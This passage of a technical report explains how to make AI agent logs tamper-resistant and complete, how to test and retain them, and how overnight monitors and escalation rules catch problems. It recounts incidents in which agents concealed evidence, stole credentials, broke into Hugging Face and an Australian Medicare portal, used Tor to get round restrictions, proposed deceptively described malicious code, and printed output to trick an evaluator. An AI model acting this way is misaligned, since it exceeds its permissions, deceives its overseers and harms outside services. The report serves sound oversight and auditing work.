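This condition must hold for every way the agent could conceal the violation. Suppose the gain is 10 and the penalty is 1,000. With no concealment, c is 0 and d is 1, so the provider must audit 1 percent of sessions. If the agent can halve the chance of detection at a cost of 2, the provider must audit 1.6 percent. If the agent can erase all the evidence at a cost of 2, d is 0, and no amount of auditing or increase in the penalty will deter it. If erasing the evidence costs 12, the agent has no reason to do it, because the cost exceeds the gain. In this model, keeping the log out of the agent's reach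 therefore matters more than auditing more often.

Gans and Holden find that rare audits can deter every type of agent under three conditions. The evidence must survive attempts to conceal it, the agent must be unable to learn in advance whether it will be audited, and the possible penalty must be larger than the loss of the task's reward. A firm could meet the second condition by choosing which sessions to audit only after they have ended. If agents can erase the evidence, the provider has to make concealment harder or make violations less attractive, for example by giving credit for stopping when a task is impossible.

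They apply this to the July incident and conclude that the evidence of the main violation survived the tampering attempts that investigators observed. In their view, the other two conditions failed because the agents expected at worst to lose credit for tasks that many of them could not solve anyway, and because OpenAI had fixed the scorer in advance, which made it worth learning about. A second theoretical study of the incident, *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), also finds that a more credible check on how agents got their answers gives them a stronger incentive to tamper with the evidence.

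Both studies are theoretical. Gans and Holden's working paper has not been peer reviewed, and it does not measure how often real agents conceal anything. A trained model may not weigh consequences and odds as the equations assume, and Gans and Holden note that a stated penalty need not change what an agent prefers. The sales firm rents a model that someone else trained, so it could not set the penalty anyway, but it can still decide where its log is kept and who can change it.

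## Testing whether a log is complete

A log may be incomplete even if the agent cannot tamper with it. Hashes and signatures protect only the entries that reached the log, and a reader with nothing to compare the log against will rarely notice a missing entry. To find a gap, someone has to learn of an action from another source and then look for it in the log. That source can be a tester's list of actions they arranged, or a record that a different system kept for another purpose.

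### List every way an agent can start

The tester first needs a list of the ways an agent can start, because the log may miss sessions that start in some of those ways. At the sales firm, a manager can start the agent from a chat window and a developer from a terminal. A schedule, an incoming email, a program with an API key or another agent can also start it. The list should include restarts after a crash, because the recorder may not restart with the agent.

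Testers can easily forget optional features. For example, OpenAI lets models delegate work to other agents in only a fraction of its training and evaluation runs, so a test that used only ordinary runs would never test delegation. The firm can check its list against the model provider's usage figures. If the figures include a key that matches nothing on the list, someone is running an agent the tester doesn't know about.

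### Plant harmless actions

A planted test event is a harmless action that the tester arranges in advance and the agent carries out in the normal way. The agent might read a file made for the test, change the postcode of a fictitious customer, or request a page from the firm's own web server. Each event has a unique number in its file name or address, so the tester can search for it. The test events should include a command that fails, an action that the permission rules refuse, a memory write and a message to a sub-agent, because a log that holds every successful tool call may still omit all of these.

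The tester should keep the list from both the agent and the team that maintains the log, because a team that knew the schedule might watch the recorder more closely on the scheduled nights.

The tester should run each action through each route twice, once with a person present and once with nobody there. A run still counts as attended if the tester's session is open, even at 02:00, because logging can depend on the tester's login or connection. For the unattended run, the tester should log out, close the laptop and let the schedule start the agent.

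Agents don't always follow instructions, so the tester should confirm each action at its destination, such as the test web server or the fictitious customer's database row. If the tester asks for 100 actions and the agent carries out 97, the log should not be marked down for missing the three that never ran. After allowing time for delayed entries to arrive, the tester marks each event as complete, partial or absent in the log. A tool call logged without its result is partial, and the firm should count it as a failure if an investigator would need the result.

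### Compare the log with records that others keep

Planted events cover only the routes and actions that the tester thought of. To find other gaps, the firm should take real events from an independent source and look for them in the log.

| Source | Gap it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Network records | Connections that match no logged action | Usually the contents, and anything that stayed on one machine |
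| Cloud or model provider's bill | Computing time or model calls that match no logged session | What the agent did with them |
| Receiving service | Requests that arrived but have no log entry | Often, which session sent them |

For example, if the sales firm's log holds 41,200 model calls for a month and the provider bills the firm for 44,000, the log is missing at least 2,800 calls, or 6.4 percent of those billed. The true number could be higher, because 500 calls logged twice would hide another 500 missing ones. The firm should remove duplicates and then compare the two counts hour by hour for each API key, which would also show whether the missing calls cluster at night.

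A service that receives agents' requests may notice activity that the operator has not recognised as its own, as Hugging Face did in July. The operator can check for such activity routinely by asking the services its agents use most for a list of requests from its accounts in a sample week.

A test for missing entries has to start from a source outside the log and look for matching entries in the log. Starting from log entries and looking for matches elsewhere can expose false entries but not missing ones. Wijk and colleagues built a collection of about 110,000 board messages by starting from the July transcripts. They point out that this method could not have revealed missing transcripts, but that tracing messages from the board to transcripts could have.

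### How METR and Redwood traced 100 messages

To trace the messages, the investigators drew 100 at random from those posted to the board between July 7 and 13, excluding files. An AI analysis agent then searched the transcripts for the tool call that wrote each message. It had instructions to search exhaustively and to try other methods if it failed at first.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
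| Found the agent and the exact tool call | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ends before the message | 3 |
| Found the agent, but a container reset had erased that period | 2 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the tool call, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found the agent that probably wrote a script that posted the message, but not when the script posted it | 1 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

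These rows add up to 101. They list seven messages with a known agent but no known tool call, while the accompanying text gives six. The discrepancy is too small to change the conclusions.

The investigators estimated their agents' share of the board's activity at well over 95 percent, based on the about 99 messages they could link to an agent. They estimated the transcripts' coverage at a bit over 90 percent, based on the 93 exact matches. A firm should report both figures for its own log, because a log can include every agent and still be missing some of their actions.

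The failures also helped explain the gaps. The three late messages came 30 minutes, two hours and about three and a half hours after the transcripts ended. A background process posted the last one, so the agent may already have finished. Both messages lost to resets came from the same agent, which noted in its reasoning that it had seen messages it did not remember sending.

A separate calculation suggested that resets had erased 3 to 4 percent of the agents' activity after they found the board, which fits the sample. The calculation first gave 7.5 percent of running time, which the investigators thought was too high for activity. OpenAI redacted their reasons, so outsiders cannot check the adjustment.

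An earlier version of the check led OpenAI to invite the investigators back to work with a fuller set of transcripts. On their second visit, when they had about 285 transcripts, the investigators sampled 100 messages and found 15 about the attack on Hugging Face, but could trace only three of them to the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25 percent. That result suggested that the set held roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity, allowing for missed matches.

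OpenAI also searched again for the original 15 messages and found six, twice as many as the investigators had. A hurried search can therefore make a log look less complete than it is. The later check drew its sample from one message board, so it provides little evidence about agents that never posted there or actions that nobody mentioned there.

### How much a sample can show

A sample gives only an estimate of coverage, the share of actions that the log holds. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range around that estimate. If p is the share found, n is the number of events checked and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval, the two ends of the range are:

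`(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 - p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)`

Over many repeated samples, about 95 percent of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true coverage. If a test found 95 of 100 events, for example, the range would be about 89 to 98 percent. A firm that requires 95 percent coverage could not claim to have shown it, because the range extends below 95 percent.

The same formula gives about 86 to 97 percent for the 93 messages that the investigators traced to an exact action, and just under 95 to almost 100 percent for the 99 that they linked to an agent. "Well over 95 percent" is a fair best estimate, but the sample alone does not quite rule out a lower figure.

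Even if a tester finds all 100 events, the lower end of the range is only about 96 percent. To raise it to 99 percent, the tester would have to check about 380 events and find every one.

The formula assumes that each event is a separate chance to find a fault. The firm learns little more from fifty events planted during one five-minute outage than it would from one, so the tester should spread the events over many sessions and nights.

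A test can also overrepresent the parts of a record that are already good. Wijk and colleagues tested their reconstructed timestamps by hiding about 139,000 known times, one by one, and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds. But known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered stretches with many of them. Wijk and colleagues warn that estimates may be off by hours where known times are sparse.

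### Compare attended and unattended runs

The firm should calculate coverage separately for attended and unattended runs. In another invented test, the log holds 99 of 100 planted events from attended runs and 82 of 100 from unattended runs. The combined figure of 90.5 percent would hide the lower coverage in unattended runs. It would also be too high if most of the agent's actions took place in unattended runs. If 70 percent did, overall coverage would be about 87 percent.

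The gap between the two groups is 17 points. An approximate 95 percent range for it is:

`(p1 - p2) ± 1.96 × √(p1(1 - p1)/n1 + p2(1 - p2)/n2)`

Here p1 and p2 are the shares found and n1 and n2 are the numbers of events checked. The range is roughly 9 to 25 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The comparison is fair only if both groups contain the same mix of actions and routes. Otherwise the night runs may look worse just because they include more scripts.

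The tester should next sort the 18 missing events by route. If 15 of them came from scheduled jobs, the tester should examine how those jobs start and sign in before changing anything else.

### Estimate what two records both missed

With two records of the same activity, the firm can also estimate how many actions appear in neither. Ecologists use this method to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see what share of a later catch carries the mark. If one record holds n1 actions, another holds n2, and m actions appear in both, the estimated total is:

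`N = n1 × n2 / m`

In a hypothetical week, the harness log holds 900 requests to outside services, the network gateway's log holds 800, and 720 appear in both. The harness log therefore contains 90 percent of the gateway's requests. If it also contains 90 percent of the requests the gateway missed, its 900 entries are 90 percent of all requests, and the total, N, is 1,000. Together the two logs hold 980 different requests, so about 20 appear in neither.

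This works only if the two logs miss requests independently. For example, both logs might send their entries over the same network link with no local buffer. If that link fails for part of a night while the agent makes another 250 requests over a different connection, neither log records them, and the estimate stays at 1,000 when the true total is 1,250. The firm then believes that its harness log covers 90 percent of requests and that the two logs together cover 98 percent, when the real figures are 72 percent and about 78 percent.

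Poor matching causes the opposite error. If the clocks disagree and the tester fails to match 36 of the 720 pairs, the estimated total rises to about 1,053 and the harness log seems to cover only 85.5 percent of that total.

A tester can detect a fault shared by two recorders by planting events, because the tester's list of those events depends on neither recorder. If one log misses 10 percent of events, the other misses 20 percent, and their faults are independent, about 2 in every 100 events would be missing from both. A tester who found 10 of 100 planted events missing from both would have good reason to look for something the recorders share, such as a disk, a credential or a network link.

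### The restore drill

A complete log is of little use if nobody outside the team can understand it. In a restore drill, the firm gives an outsider the records of one session and sees which questions that person can answer. The session should have run unattended and be old enough that the firm has to fetch its records from the archive. It should also contain some planted events, so that the firm knows some of the right answers in advance.

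The outsider should load the archived copy onto a clean machine, open the restricted text store and check the records against an independently kept hash. This step can fail even when every entry exists, for example if the only employee with the key to the text store has left the company.

The outsider then answers the seven questions that the Novak complaint raised, which range from what the agent was told to who was present. The list of questions that OpenAI agreed on with METR and Redwood suggests also asking whether the agent tried to conceal anything and whether it worked with other agents.

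The outsider should write down an answer to each question, with the record that supports it, before speaking to any staff. The tester then marks each question as answered correctly, answered wrongly or unanswerable from the log. Wrong answers deserve the most attention, because in a real inquiry they could lead investigators to stop searching too early.

Investigators of real incidents need more than a log. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants them to have complete transcripts or environments in which to reconstruct events, and to be able to interview staff. Over three visits to OpenAI, the METR and Redwood investigators spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers, partly to learn how the company had put the datasets together. In a drill, whenever the outsider has to ask staff a question, such as what a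 field means or when a known gap occurred, the firm should write down the answer and store it with the log.

The firm should also record how long the drill takes and what it costs. The METR and Redwood investigators used about $400,000 worth of free model access over six days of analysis. Analyzing a single session should cost far less, but a person cannot simply read through a transcript of millions of tokens.

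### Acceptance tests

A firm should run these tests before it relies on a log, and again after any change to the harness, the credentials or the vendor's settings. Datadog's retests of Copilot Studio showed that a single pass is not enough. The thresholds below are illustrative, and a hospital may need stricter ones than the sales firm.

| Test | The log passes if |
|---|---|
| Ways to start an agent | Every key and service account in the provider's usage figures matches a route on the list |
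| Planted events, attended | The lower end of the 95 percent interval is at least 95 percent; with 100 events, this means finding all of them |
| Planted events, unattended | It meets the same standard in a separate sample |
| Independent source | The log holds every event in a random sample of 100 from network, billing or service records |
| Collector disconnected overnight | No actions are missing after it reconnects, and the agent stopped wherever the firm's rule required it to |
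| Restore drill | An outsider answers all nine questions correctly from the records alone |

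## Who reads the log when nobody is on duty

A log can pass every acceptance test and still go unread until morning. In several incidents in 2026, there were records of what agents were doing, but nobody acted on them for hours, days or even months.

### Four delays

| Case | Time before anyone noticed | Time from notice to action |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber evaluation, July | Up to 3 days | 1 hour to end all runs |
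| OpenAI's alert of June 27 | About a day after agents gained administrator rights | 8 days to take the compromised server offline |
| OpenAI's alert of July 19 | 11 days after agents set up their message board | 5 hours 34 minutes to start stopping the runs |
| Australia's Medicare portal, June | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days to email the agency, which read the email almost 36 hours later |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, responded fastest. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system on the morning of July 28. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. They ended every run within the hour. But the unauthorised activity had begun on July 25. General network monitoring raised the alert because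 an agent had used Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, to get round restrictions on a code-hosting site. An agent doing the same things over an ordinary connection might have continued for longer. AISI is now adding monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run.

OpenAI's on-call staff knew about the message board on June 27 but let the run continue, and by June 29 agents were running their own commands on the package server. The server failed under the load on July 4, and OpenAI found that agents had administrator rights only after a second alert the next day. OpenAI also reports that an internal team had seen an agent using the message board around May 26. In early July, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know how significant the board was. By then, people had read the evidence at least twice but had not passed it to those leaders in a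 form that made them act.

The alert on July 19 came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also took control of a host machine and created an administrator account. The break-in at Hugging Face had begun eight days earlier, on a Saturday, but OpenAI's report does not attribute the missed warning to weekend staffing.

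The Medicare case took longest. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails released to parliament, dates the break-in to the early morning of June 19 in Canberra, or June 18 UTC. OpenAI had documented the incident by August 12, after a review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and emailed the agency on September 10.

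That email went to an address for security tips from the public. Services Australia's security centre runs around the clock, but staff didn't find the message until they checked the inbox the following afternoon. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said an investigation would also ask why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

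OpenAI's records were detailed enough that, months later, it could describe which files the agent had read and report no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Searching old logs can establish what happened and who needs to know, but by then it is too late to intervene. A firm should also agree in advance on whom to contact at each outside service its agents use, and keep trying until a person confirms receipt.

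### An escalation rule, step by step

An escalation rule sets out who hears about a problem, how quickly, and what happens if they do nothing. OpenAI published one in August as part of its response to the July incident:

1. Automated monitors read agents' reasoning and actions, looking for signs such as deception, data theft or attempts to get round security. OpenAI aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools.
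2. When a monitor finds something, a system notifies security and research staff. The goal is to do this within 30 minutes.
3. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. Those staff can end the experiment.
4. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
5. If nobody answers within a short time, the system ends the evaluation itself. OpenAI was still building this step when it published the plan.

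Step 4 changes what happens when people are unsure. It would have required the on-call staff to pause the June run, because what they had found was real. This assumes the alert would have triggered a page, but it might not have, because a scan of the internal network may not count as severe.

The two half-hours can add up to an hour, and the first starts only when a monitor detects something. On July 11, agents first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 and posted live credentials on their message board at 05:04. If a monitor had detected the extraction immediately and the notice had taken the full 30 minutes, it would have arrived four minutes after the credentials were posted, but about 11 hours before agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's machines.

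OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. Agents had revived the message board on July 8 and taken control of a sandbox's host machine on July 9, so there was activity to detect by then. But OpenAI made this judgement after it knew what to look for, and it gives no figure for how often the same monitors raise false alarms. A page would also have helped only if the person who answered it had made a different decision from the staff on June 27.

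### The same rule at the sales firm

The overnight firm could run a small version of this rule. The times below are illustrative.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:10 | The agent merges 4,112 rows |
| 02:12 | An automated reader flags the merge, because the agent had earlier counted about 300 duplicates |
| 02:13 | The harness blocks further changes to the customer table, and the paging system calls the engineer on call |
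| 02:23 | The engineer has not answered, so the system calls a second person |
| 02:43 | Nobody has dismissed the alert, so the harness pauses the session and the firm's billing system holds the 06:00 invoices |

The firm blocks changes before anyone answers because a few idle hours do it little harm. This is stricter than OpenAI's rule. The firm also has to hold the invoices, because a separate system sends them and Novak's brother would still get the wrong one if only the agent were paused.

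Paging someone could not have prevented the merge, because it took less than three seconds. To prevent an action, a check has to run before it. OpenAI's coding agent has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model reads any tool call that needs extra permissions before it runs, and then either blocks it or asks the user. At night the user may not reply, so an unanswered request should count as a refusal.

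### How well automated readers find the fault

Nobody can read every session overnight, so these rules depend on a language model to read the log. Researchers test such readers by giving them the log of a failed task and asking where the task went wrong. *Agent accuracy* is the share of logs in which the reader names the right agent, and *step accuracy* is the share in which it names the right step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the right step as the earliest one whose error ultimately causes the failure. An agent may act many times in a log, so a reader can pick the right agent but the wrong step.

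*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When dataset of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), it contains 184 logs, 126 from systems assembled by an algorithm and 58 from one designed by people. Human experts discussed each log until they agreed on the cause. Zhang and colleagues tried giving the reader the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time, and having it repeatedly narrow down which part held the error. The best accuracy was 53.5 percent for identifying the agent responsible and 14.2 percent for identifying the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

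*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) set a harder task, because a log could contain several errors and the reader had to find and classify them. Four people with debugging experience marked 841 errors in 148 traces of agents that searched for information or fixed software. In one trace, the agent wrote that it would call a search agent, but its code only printed the request. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11 percent for identifying both the type and location of errors. Some traces exceeded the models' input limits. A reader that has to split a log into pieces may see an error in one piece and its consequences in another.

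Those scores come from models that are now well over a year old, so current readers are probably better. But locating the step is still hard. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), from October, finds that step accuracy remains markedly below agent accuracy for every method it tests on Who&When. When a language model simply screened the log, it had these results:

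| Logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| System designed by people | 53.45% | 18.97% |
| Systems built by an algorithm | 42.06% | 29.35% |

The paper's own method, which traces how an error spreads from step to step, has the best step accuracy on both sets. The first set has only 58 logs, and the simple reader found the right step in 11 of them (18.97 percent), so small differences between methods mean little.

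A newer dataset, Who&When Pro, is much larger. *ReCast* (2026) describes how the dataset's creators took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept those that then failed. This produced 12,326 failed runs, each with a known cause. However, an inserted error may be easier or harder to spot than one an agent makes itself.

Test conditions can also make a reader look more accurate than it would be in real use. *BLADE* (2026) guards against this by withholding the task's correct answer, which an overnight monitor wouldn't have either, and removing labels that would reveal where the error was inserted. *DeFA* (2026) also counts how often a reader comes within one or three steps of the error, which would usually be close enough for a person woken at 02:13.

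These scores don't measure how well a reader would work as an alarm, because every log in these tests contains a failure. A night monitor has to pick out a few bad sessions from many good ones. The tests also mostly concern mistakes. Deliberate rule-breaking may be easier to catch than mistakes if the agent writes about it openly, as the July agents did, and harder if it doesn't.

### What went wrong when agents read the July transcripts

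Wijk and colleagues could not have covered the July transcripts in six days without AI agents to read them, but the agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. Checking the agents' work was difficult because a line of reasoning or a message often made no sense without a lot of surrounding text. The agents' reports also often didn't highlight the most important findings.

In one example, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a description that made the change look harmless. The analysis agent that wrote up the incident did not make clear that it was malicious and deceptive. The investigators then asked a second analysis agent, running the same model, to review the case. It made the error worse by suggesting that the first agent might have *overstated* the problem, because the other agents on the message board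 had approved the change.

Better prompts helped somewhat, but the investigators believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. A monitor with the same habit could read a plan to break a rule and repeat the agent's excuse for it. Having the monitor quote the log entries behind each alert is safer, because a program can then check that the quotations exist and the person on call can judge them directly.

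The log may also contain text meant to mislead whoever reads it. OpenAI found that its agents had sometimes printed output designed to trick the automated evaluator. An automated reader's only tool should be one that raises an alarm, and nothing in the log should be able to switch that alarm off.

### False alarms and the cost of stopping

Even an accurate reader will mostly raise false alarms if real problems are rare. Let p be the share of sessions with a real problem, r the share of those that the reader flags, and f the share of harmless sessions that it flags by mistake. The share of alerts that are real is:

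`q = (r × p) / (r × p + f × (1 - p))`

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one session in 1,000 has a serious problem, and that the reader flags 90 percent of sessions with serious problems and 1 percent of harmless ones. Then q is about 8 percent. A firm that ran 1,000 sessions a night would get about 11 alerts, ten of them false. If each alert took half an hour to check, the person on call would spend more than five hours a night checking alerts and might soon start dismissing them unread.

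A second reader could check each alert before the firm wakes anyone. If it had the same accuracy and made its errors independently, the firm would get about one false alarm every ten nights but catch only 81 percent of real problems. Two copies of one model are unlikely to err independently, as the July review suggests. A simple rule that compares the number of changed rows with the expected number may be a better second check than another language model.

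An alert that is probably false can still justify a pause. If H is the harm that a pause would prevent and C is the cost of pausing, the firm should pause when:

`q × H > C`

At q = 8 percent, a pause that costs the sales firm £300 is worthwhile if it would prevent more than £3,750 of harm. For the hospital's message-sorting agent, C would be much higher.

Ending a session is riskier than pausing it, because the agent may lose its working state and investigators may lose evidence. OpenAI can accept that risk for evaluations, which it can usually run again. A firm whose agents work for customers would do better to pause the session when nobody answers, save a copy of its state, and leave it paused until someone reviews it.

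The firm should test the whole chain by planting a severe alert at 03:00 with the on-call phone switched off. The test passes if the second person gets the call, the session pauses on time, and the log records when each happened.

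## How long to keep logs, who may see them, and what the law requires

An engineer who answers an alert at night can see whatever the recorder has written that night, but an investigator who arrives months later can see only what the firm kept. The law sets a minimum retention period for some firms but lets them decide most of what the log contains.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act's logging duties cover only systems it classes as high-risk. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* lists among these AI used for recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and safety components in products such as medical devices. Most AI falls into a minimal-risk category. The sales firm's agent, which merges customer records, is probably not high-risk, but an agent that ranks job applicants would be. The hospital's message-sorting agent might also be high-risk if it decides which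 patients need emergency care.

The Act distinguishes a system's provider from its deployer. The provider develops the system and sells it or puts it to use under its own name, while the deployer uses it professionally. A firm that builds a recruitment agent on a rented model may be both.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system's provider | Design the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
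| 19 | The system's provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | The deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events that help people identify risks, monitor its operation and detect substantial modifications. It lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. For each use, these systems must record the start and end times, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the articles prescribe no fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation.

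The European Commission's *Article 26* requires logs to be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change this period. Financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

Articles 19 and 26(6) of the EU AI Act require providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to keep logs only to the extent that the logs are "under their control". When an agent runs on a rented model, the model company may hold the only readable copy of the agent's reasoning. If that company is neither the agent's provider nor its deployer, these articles do not require it to keep the copy, so the firm renting the model has to require this by contract.

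These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's amendment to the Act, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect another extension, because the dates are fixed whether or not technical standards are ready.

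The exemption could cause disputes about agents because their developers often replace the model or the harness. If a firm changes the model behind its recruitment agent in January 2028, it may have to show whether this was a significant change in design. The version and configuration entries in its log would be useful evidence.

The amendment mentions agentic AI only in a list of codes describing which systems an assessment body is qualified to examine. It also lets the EU's AI Office fine companies under its supervision for answering a request with incomplete or misleading information. A company that hands over a log with known gaps should therefore disclose the gaps.

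### Standards and American laws

ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI logging, could supply the fields that the Act leaves out. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, the standard covers what a system should be able to log and how to structure the information. Its published scope refers to AI systems in general and does not mention agents.

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft. DIN, the German standards body, lists the standard as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*, but still labels the European version a final draft. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives that version a publication date of 14 June 2027. Europe is also preparing its own logging standard, prEN 18229-1. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went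 to national standards bodies for comment in May.

The US standards agency, NIST, began an initiative on standards for AI agents in early 2026, and its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on how agents could log their actions in a form that others can verify. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, covers logging in its AI Security Verification Standard, a voluntary checklist for firms. In October 2026, Kainan and Hershman wrote that no standard for tracing agents' work had yet been widely adopted.

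California and New York laws on frontier AI (the most capable models) require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither law requires a log of every agent session. California's five-year retention rule applies only to the unredacted versions of documents that developers publish with redactions. Neither law covers a firm that only rents a model.

A developer could report an incident as the law requires and still be unable to explain it. California generally allows 15 days for a report and New York allows 72 hours, but both periods start only once the developer knows about the incident, which may be months after the relevant session.

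### Choosing a retention period

A firm should keep logs for longer than the longest delay it can reasonably expect between a session and someone asking about it. In the Medicare case, Services Australia read OpenAI's warning about 12 weeks after the break-in. If the agency had kept server logs for only 30 days, those from the break-in would already have been gone, and even with 90 days it would have had less than a week to save them.

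The delay should be counted from the earliest session that matters, which may be well before the harm. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that six months may be too short for an attack that builds up in small steps. Suppose an attacker plants a false rule in an agent's memory:

`retention period ≥ time from planting to harm + time from harm to discovery + time to freeze the records`

If the rule causes its first bad merge after 120 days, a customer notices 75 days later, and the complaint takes 14 days to reach someone who can stop deletion, the firm needs to keep its logs for at least 209 days. If it kept them for only 183 days, it would still have the record of the bad merge but not the record of the session that explains it.

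Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending it when someone needs to investigate. They also suggest longer periods for agents that handle riskier work, such as financial decisions. The sales firm could use a schedule like this one:

| Session | Keep metadata and text for |
|---|---|
| Read customer data but changed nothing | 6 months |
| Changed customer data, an agent's memory or permissions | 13 months |
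| Connected with a complaint, alert or legal claim | Until the inquiry and any appeal have ended |

Keeping logs for thirteen months would cover a customer who notices an error only in an annual statement. Records of memory changes need the longer period even when the changes look harmless, because a change can affect many later sessions.

When a complaint arrives, the firm should freeze the logs of the session the customer mentions, its parent session, any sub-agents, and the sessions that wrote the memory any of these read, along with the matching database and network records. On the same day, it should also ask the model provider and any outside services to preserve their copies, since those may expire sooner.

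The program that deletes old records should check for a freeze before each deletion. It should then log which records it deleted, when, and under which rule. Otherwise an investigator who finds a month missing cannot tell whether the records expired normally or someone removed them.

### Provider defaults and zero retention

A firm should not rely on its model provider for backup copies of its logs. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies, or longer if the law required it. Providers change these periods, which can also differ between one company's products, so the firm should check the terms for each product its agents use.

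OpenAI and Anthropic also offer approved customers zero data retention, which means the provider does not store inputs and outputs by default. A hospital or law firm may want this so that an intruder can't steal its confidential text from the provider's archives. The agreement covers only the provider's systems, so the customer can still keep a full log.

| What an investigator needs | If the provider keeps data for 30 days | Under zero retention |
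|---|---|---|
| The exact input | A second copy to compare with the firm's log | Only the firm's log |
| The raw reasoning | Possibly the provider's copy | Encrypted blocks, if the firm saved them and the provider can and will decrypt them |
| Similar behaviour in earlier sessions | Up to 30 days of sessions that the provider could search | Only sessions that the firm kept |

Losing the second copy matters even when the firm's own log is complete. If someone accuses the firm of editing the log after an incident, the provider has nothing to compare it with, so the outside anchors described earlier become more important.

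Under zero retention, the provider also can't review past sessions. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion by reviewing old runs, which it could not have done if it had never stored them. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible under zero retention, and suggest that providers could limit the risk of misuse by being strict about which customers qualify. This seems reasonable, but it doesn't help when an honest customer's agent goes wrong. For unattended agents, the provider should agree to zero retention only if the contract requires the customer to keep its own full log.

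### What it costs to store every input

Firms sometimes reject full logging because they expect it to take too much storage. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps, and each adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation. The harness sends the whole conversation to the model at each step, so the first input has 2,000 tokens, the second has 4,000, and the last has 400,000.

If the recorder stores only the additions, it needs space for 400,000 tokens. If it stores every input in full, it needs:

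`2,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + 200) = 2,000 × (200 × 201) / 2 = 40,200,000 tokens`

That is about 100 times as much, and the ratio grows with the length of the session. At roughly four bytes per token, the additions take 1.6 megabytes and the full inputs take 161 megabytes. A firm that ran 1,000 such sessions a night and kept the logs for six months would need about 293 gigabytes for the additions or 29.4 terabytes for the full inputs. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing the full six months of logs would cost about $6 a month for the additions or $590 a month for the full inputs.

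Storing only the additions has a serious flaw, because it doesn't show what the harness later removed. The recorder should store each piece of text once, under its hash, and keep an ordered list of the pieces in every input:

| Model call | Pieces in the input, in order | New text to store |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions, request | Instructions, request |
| 2 | Instructions, request, result 1 | Result 1 |
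| 3 | Instructions, request, result 1, result 2 | Result 2 |
| 4, after compaction | Instructions, summary | Summary |

An investigator recovers the fourth input by fetching the instructions and the summary and joining them in that order. The list shows that the model no longer had result 1, although the store still holds it. The recorder must also keep the labels and spacing that the harness put between the pieces, and a hash of the complete input so that the investigator can check the reconstruction.

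The lists take up space too. With one new piece per step and 32 bytes per hash, 200 complete lists would need about 640 kilobytes. The recorder can avoid most of this by writing "the previous list plus this piece" and storing a complete list only after compaction or another edit.

Small changes can undo the saving. If the harness puts the current time inside a 10,000-token block of instructions, the block's hash changes at every call, and the recorder stores a new copy each time. Over 200 calls, that adds two million tokens, five times as many as the conversation itself. Storing the time separately avoids this.

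### Personal data, workers and secrets

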